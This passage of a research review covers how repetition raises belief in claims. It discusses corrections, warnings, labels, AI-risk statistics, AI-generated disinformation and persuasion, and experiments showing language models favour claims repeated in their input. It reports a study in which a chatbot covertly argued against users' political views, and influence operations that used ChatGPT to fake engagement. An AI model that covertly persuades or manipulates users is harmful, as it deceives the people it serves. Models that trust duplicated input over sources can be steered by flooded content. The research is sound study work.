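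But knowledge cannot explain all the evidence. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues used claims about invented brands, which nobody could check against memory, in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025). In the first experiment, 527 people read claims labelled as advertising or scientific findings. About a minute later, they rated repeated claims as truer than new ones. The effect was much the same whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of the claims, and the advertising label made no significant difference. In the second experiment, 519 people judged the truth of each claim as they read it, and the effect disappeared.

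Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim store a "true" or "false" tag with it in memory and sometimes recall the tag later. This fits their second experiment, in which the advertising label did lower later ratings slightly. Brashier's team told students not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, so the students may have relied less on such tags.

The difference matters because people gradually forget their earlier judgments. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found that the repetition effect returned after a week even though people had judged the statements when they first read them. Similarly, in Pennycook's third study, participants had seen some fake headlines only once before the one-week follow-up and had rated their accuracy at the time, yet they still rated them slightly more accurate than new ones. Judging a claim early therefore seems to protect fairly well in the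 short term, but it is unknown whether the protection lasts beyond two days for claims that people can check against their own knowledge.

Calvillo and Smelter asked people to rate news headlines for either interest or truth. In both experiments in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, repetition raised later accuracy ratings only after the interest task.

In research on sharing, "accuracy prompt" has a different meaning. A researcher or platform reminds people about accuracy, often by asking them to judge one unrelated headline, and then measures which other posts they choose to share. The aim is to stop people from sharing things they would recognize as false if they thought about it. Even if a prompt reduces such sharing, that does not show that a false headline will seem less true the next time people see it.

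### Warnings that some claims are false

Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020) found that warning people before the exposure phase that some statements would be false cut the effect roughly in half, but a warning before the test phase did not help. Ye and colleagues found no significant benefit at either stage. For warnings before exposure, the average effect was 0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not significant after they adjusted for other features of the studies.

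The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jalbert and her coauthors varied the warning within their own experiments, while the meta-analysis mostly compares different experiments. Many papers also did not state whether participants received a warning, so the meta-analysis lacks this information for 162 of its 366 effect sizes. Only 41 of the rest clearly involved no warning. Asking people to judge truth also implies that some statements are false, so an explicit warning may add little. Jalbert's experiments are the better evidence on whether a warning can work, though the pooled results suggest that its benefit is not large in every setting.

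If warnings do weaken the effect, most experiments underestimate how much repetition affects unsuspecting readers. In papers that reported whether participants were warned, about four in five effect sizes came from people who had been told to expect falsehoods.

### Labels and feedback on particular claims

A general warning leaves readers to work out which claims are false. Signs attached to particular claims (veracity cues) weaken the illusory truth effect more. The average effect was *g* = 0.43 without a cue. When participants saw a sign during the exposure phase that a statement was false, the effect reversed to *g* = −0.18, meaning they later rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

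Ye and colleagues also compared types of cue. They report the results as effect sizes, but the numbers are consistent with changes relative to no cue, and the table lists them as such.

| Sign that a statement is false | Change in the effect | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback at the end of the exposure phase | −1.12 | 7 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| An unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
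| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| A label such as "disputed" | +0.04 | 5 |

The numbers of results are small, and only the difference between delayed feedback and cautious wording was reported as significant. The evidence on sources is less consistent than the table suggests. The advertising label in Bell's first experiment had no significant effect. Begg and colleagues found in 1992 that people still rated repeated statements as truer than new ones after learning that the speakers were lying. A source cue probably helps only when people remember it.

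The poor result for labels may depend on their wording. Ye and colleagues cite research in which "disputed" had little impact but a plain "false" eliminated the effect. Their analysis also excluded studies that displayed a cue while people judged truth, so it provides little evidence about labels that stay on a post and don't have to be remembered. Another study by Pennycook and coauthors found that marking some fake stories had the side effect of making unmarked ones seem more accurate.

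### Whether a correction strengthens the myth

A correction usually has to mention the claim it corrects. If people later forget the correction but still find the claim familiar, the correction could increase belief. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues raised this worry in 2005 with experiments on health claims. Three days after being told that a claim was false, older adults were more likely to remember it as true if they had been told three times rather than once. The finding led to advice that corrections should avoid repeating myths.

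A correction backfires in this sense only if people end up believing the myth more than they would have without it. Comparing three warnings with one does not test that. In 2017, Swire-Thompson, Ecker and Lewandowsky corrected common myths and followed people for up to three weeks. Belief dropped sharply and then gradually rose again, especially among older adults, but not above its starting level.

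The risk of a correction backfiring should be greatest when it introduces people to a myth they have never heard. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this in 2020 with three experiments and 1,718 participants. A week later, people who had read corrections of unfamiliar claims did not hold stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. The results varied between experiments, but overall they were strong evidence against a backfire. In the first experiment of *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, repeated exposure to fake headlines before their correction did not measurably impair how well younger or older adults distinguished true from false among the headlines they recognized.

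Repeating a myth once to correct it therefore seems safe. It may even help, since another 2017 study by Ecker and colleagues found that retractions worked better when they restated the false claim, probably because readers could see what to revise. The more serious problem is that corrections lose their effect over time, which is a reason to repeat them.

The *Debunking Handbook* (2020), by Lewandowsky, Cook, Ecker and colleagues, recommends stating the fact first, warning readers that a myth is coming, stating the myth once, explaining why it is wrong, and ending with the fact. A correction of one false claim from the first truth-effect experiment could read: "The largest marsupial is the red kangaroo. A common mistake is to name the capybara, which is large but is a rodent. The red kangaroo is the largest." The correction gives readers a fact to replace the myth, and repeating that fact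 at the end leaves it fresh in their memory.

### Dialogue with an AI system

A chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for believing a claim, whereas a written correction gives everyone the same explanation. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, but that the benefit disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

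In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also learn to spot false news themselves. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed each one with a chatbot that was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

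Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. On the new items that followed, it fell by 15.3 points between the first and last sessions, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so four weeks of practice produced little or no improvement.

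The evidence that the chatbot made people worse is weaker. The study had no comparison group that practiced without it, and 38 of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness may have contributed to the decline within sessions, and people did recover somewhat between sessions. The gain during the conversations also depended on the chatbot classifying the items correctly. Before the study, the researchers removed the 6 of 55 candidate items that it had misclassified.

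## Repeated claims about AI and false content made with AI

In public debate about AI, people constantly repeat a few statistics and slogans. No published experiment seems to have tested whether repetition makes these claims more believable. It probably does, since repetition raises truth ratings for trivia, health claims and news headlines. The size of the effect is harder to guess. Few people can check a figure about company software projects from memory, so it resembles the obscure trivia that repetition readily makes more believable. A forecast of human extinction may be more like the headlines that many readers doubt from the start.

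The effect is no reason to dismiss a familiar claim. Repetition makes true claims more believable too, and someone who accepts a slogan may have read good evidence for it. People also repeat claims they already believe, so a claim can be widely repeated and widely believed without the repetition having caused the belief. Tracing a familiar statistic to its source is a better test.

### Two statistics and their sources

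One common claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. In one question, the group asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, so half of those who answered gave at least that figure.

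The popular version usually leaves out disempowerment, which could mean that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. It also omits that only 162 people answered this question, which the survey gave to a random subset of participants. Another random group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of the same outcomes from future AI advances of any kind. The broader risk cannot be smaller than the narrower one, so chance or wording must have affected the answers.

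AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2023, which Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Among its 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question, so "half" is at the top of the range. The figure no longer rests on only 162 people, but researchers with strong views may still have been more likely to reply, since only about 15% of those invited did. Both surveys measure what researchers think and are weaker evidence about the risk itself.

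Sceptics of AI often repeat the statistic that 95% of company AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They estimated that 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for particular tasks, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting benefit.

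On those figures, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded (5% out of 20%). Most of the 95% had never run one. The mistake is easy to make because the report's summary refers to 5% of *pilots* producing large gains. The popular version also leaves out general-purpose chatbots, which 40% of organizations had successfully adopted. Even the correct figures are rough, since they rest largely on what people at a convenience sample of companies told the researchers, with no audit of costs or profits.

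### Two slogans

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that a language model strings words together according to how words combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. Language models do begin by learning to predict text, but that doesn't settle whether they represent anything beyond patterns of words, which researchers can investigate.

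In 2022, for example, Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. So at least one model trained only to predict sequences had formed a usable representation of what the sequences described. Neither the experiment nor the phrase settles how far this is true of models trained on human language.

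*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. "It" means artificial superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. The book limits its claim to superintelligence built with something like current methods and understanding, but the title leaves out both conditions. No one can test the prediction safely, but people can examine its premises, such as the claim that current training methods do not let developers reliably choose a system's goals. Someone who has only seen the title repeated has learned nothing about whether those premises hold.

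### When repetition is evidence

Sometimes hearing a claim again should make a person more confident. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then read a report of a kind that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The report doubles the odds to 2 to 4, giving a probability of 33%. After *n* independent reports of this kind, the odds are

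(1/4) × 2ⁿ

Five independent reports raise the odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%, but five copies of one report leave the probability at 33%, because the copies would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. The hundreds of articles that cite the 2022 survey count as copies. The 2023 survey adds some evidence, but less than a fully independent report would, because its questions and respondents were similar to those of the 2022 survey.

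Readers often cannot tell whether outlets reported a claim independently or copied it from one source. Suppose, for example, that an independent source publishes the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Five independent sources would all publish a false claim only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), whereas five outlets copying one source would do so 40% of the time. Weighting the two possibilities gives the following results.

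| Initial chance that all five reports share one source | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 100% | 33% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that one source copied another makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Sources that only look independent can therefore mislead a careful reader who counts them, even if the claim doesn't feel familiar.

### What cheap production adds

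One person can use a language model to write the same claim in hundreds of wordings and post them under hundreds of names. The different wordings make the posts look like separate reports, and they need not prevent an illusory truth effect, which extends even to new statements that people can infer from ones they have read. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of hundreds of fake accounts that the Midas Project found arguing for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China.

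AI also makes images easy to produce, and repetition affects how people judge them. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report: Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, showed people genuine photographs and AI-generated images. Participants later saw a mixture of these and new images and judged whether each showed something real. They judged repeated images as more credible than new ones, whether genuine or AI-generated, and the effect was similar across many kinds of image.

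The effect was stronger among people who generally found images less credible, according to *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*, a press release about the experiment from AFTAU, a group that supports Tel Aviv University. The press release suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition. Alternatively, people who already rate most images as real may have less room to raise their ratings. The participants judged whether an image was authentic, which differs from judging a claim that accompanies it, since a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

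Evidence on how often people see false AI content is scarce. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) lists 112 entries, of which 71 had political themes and 58 misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, most often through fake video or audio. Repetition can only affect people who see the content, and a catalogue like this shows what people make but not how many others see it or how many times.

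Research on social media in general gives some reason to doubt that exposure to false content does great harm. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined repeated surveys of Americans with records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. But the data concern the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic, before AI-generated content was common, and time on a platform is only a rough measure of how much false content a person sees there.

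### Attention as the limit

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and most people saw few of them, so a larger supply would change little if the audience stayed the same size. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon similarly argues that chatbots can persuade people who listen, but that it is difficult to get anyone's attention.

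Chatbots persuade people in experiments. Simon describes a study with more than 42,000 British participants in which conversations with language models moved political attitudes by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, then discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. In both studies, however, the researchers arranged the conversations.

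Generating text may cost almost nothing, but outside experiments a persuader also has to pay to reach an audience. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes this expense. They put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with about $100 with traditional campaigning.

Tadepalli describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text with voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Foreign influence operations have also struggled to engage people. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on misuse of ChatGPT gained much of a real audience, and many operations used the chatbot to write replies to their own posts.

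Tadepalli's argument from the election results is less convincing. Republicans paid for about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But many other things affect elections, and no one knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

The best evidence on long exposure comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

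| Type of persuasion | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a two-option policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, over eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. The result is reassuring about one kind of covert influence, but the study did not test the illusory truth effect, because it measured opinions about a policy rather than truth ratings. The covert chatbot could also argue its case only when its topic came up, so some participants may have seen few of its arguments.

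The point about attention applies more strongly to argument than to familiarity. A long argument can only persuade someone willing to follow it, but reading a claim once can make it seem truer later. A person could ignore a fake account's argument and still find its central claim familiar a week later. But participants in truth-effect experiments had agreed to look at every statement, whereas people online may never read the post, in which case it can't make the claim familiar to them.

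### Language models as readers

Language models are also exposed to repeated claims. Chatbots often answer questions by retrieving and summarizing documents, so text that few people read could still reach the public through a chatbot's answer. Two studies from 2026 examined how repetition affects models, though neither included the most capable ones.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models. They instructed each model to act as a social media user and gave it five successive news feeds of four posts each, with one post repeated in every feed. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment, with a separate run for each quality. A similar rise in all four ratings would suggest a general preference for familiar things, which psychologists call the mere exposure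 effect. An illusory truth effect should raise truth ratings in particular.

The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
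| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret Gemma's pattern as an illusory truth effect and Qwen's as mere exposure. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly and all its other ratings fell, while GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings did not change significantly. The interpretation of Gemma's pattern is less secure than the averages suggest. For statements that Gemma rated at the midpoint of the scale when new, repetition raised its truth and importance ratings almost equally (by 0.87 and 0.88 at the higher randomness setting), so part of the difference between the averages may come from where the ratings started.

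The experiment produced 336,000 ratings, but many of them add little evidence because the researchers ran each version three times and the models gave practically identical answers each time. The surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of all variation in the ratings, as much as the statements themselves, so a model that shows the effect in one feed may not show it in another.

None of this implies that a model has anything like the human feeling of ease. A model may favor repeated text for different reasons, such as a tendency to reproduce words already in its input.

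In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 freely downloadable AI models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organization and asked which fact was correct. They compared the probability of each answer with and without the sources' names, and found that the models generally preferred government sources, followed by newspapers and then individuals.

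They then tested one table from a government source against social media users in three ways. The last column gives the average change in the models' source preference, in percentage points, compared with testing one user against the government.

| Social media side | Different users | Copies of the table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one copy | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
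| One user, with the table repeated | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

Whenever the table appeared twice, every model switched to the social media claim. When two users shared a single table, the models kept their preference for the government. They responded mainly to the number of copies and hardly at all to the number of sources, the reverse of what they should do according to the calculation about independent reports. However, the models had to choose an answer without step-by-step reasoning, and a model that reasons first might do better.

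Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when the table appeared once. When a government source competed with a repeated claim with no named source, combining this training with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept almost three quarters of its original preference for the government source.

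In this experiment, deleting the duplicate table would have worked as well. Copies of a claim on the open web may differ in wording and format, which makes them harder to find and remove. The researchers did not test whether their training would work there.
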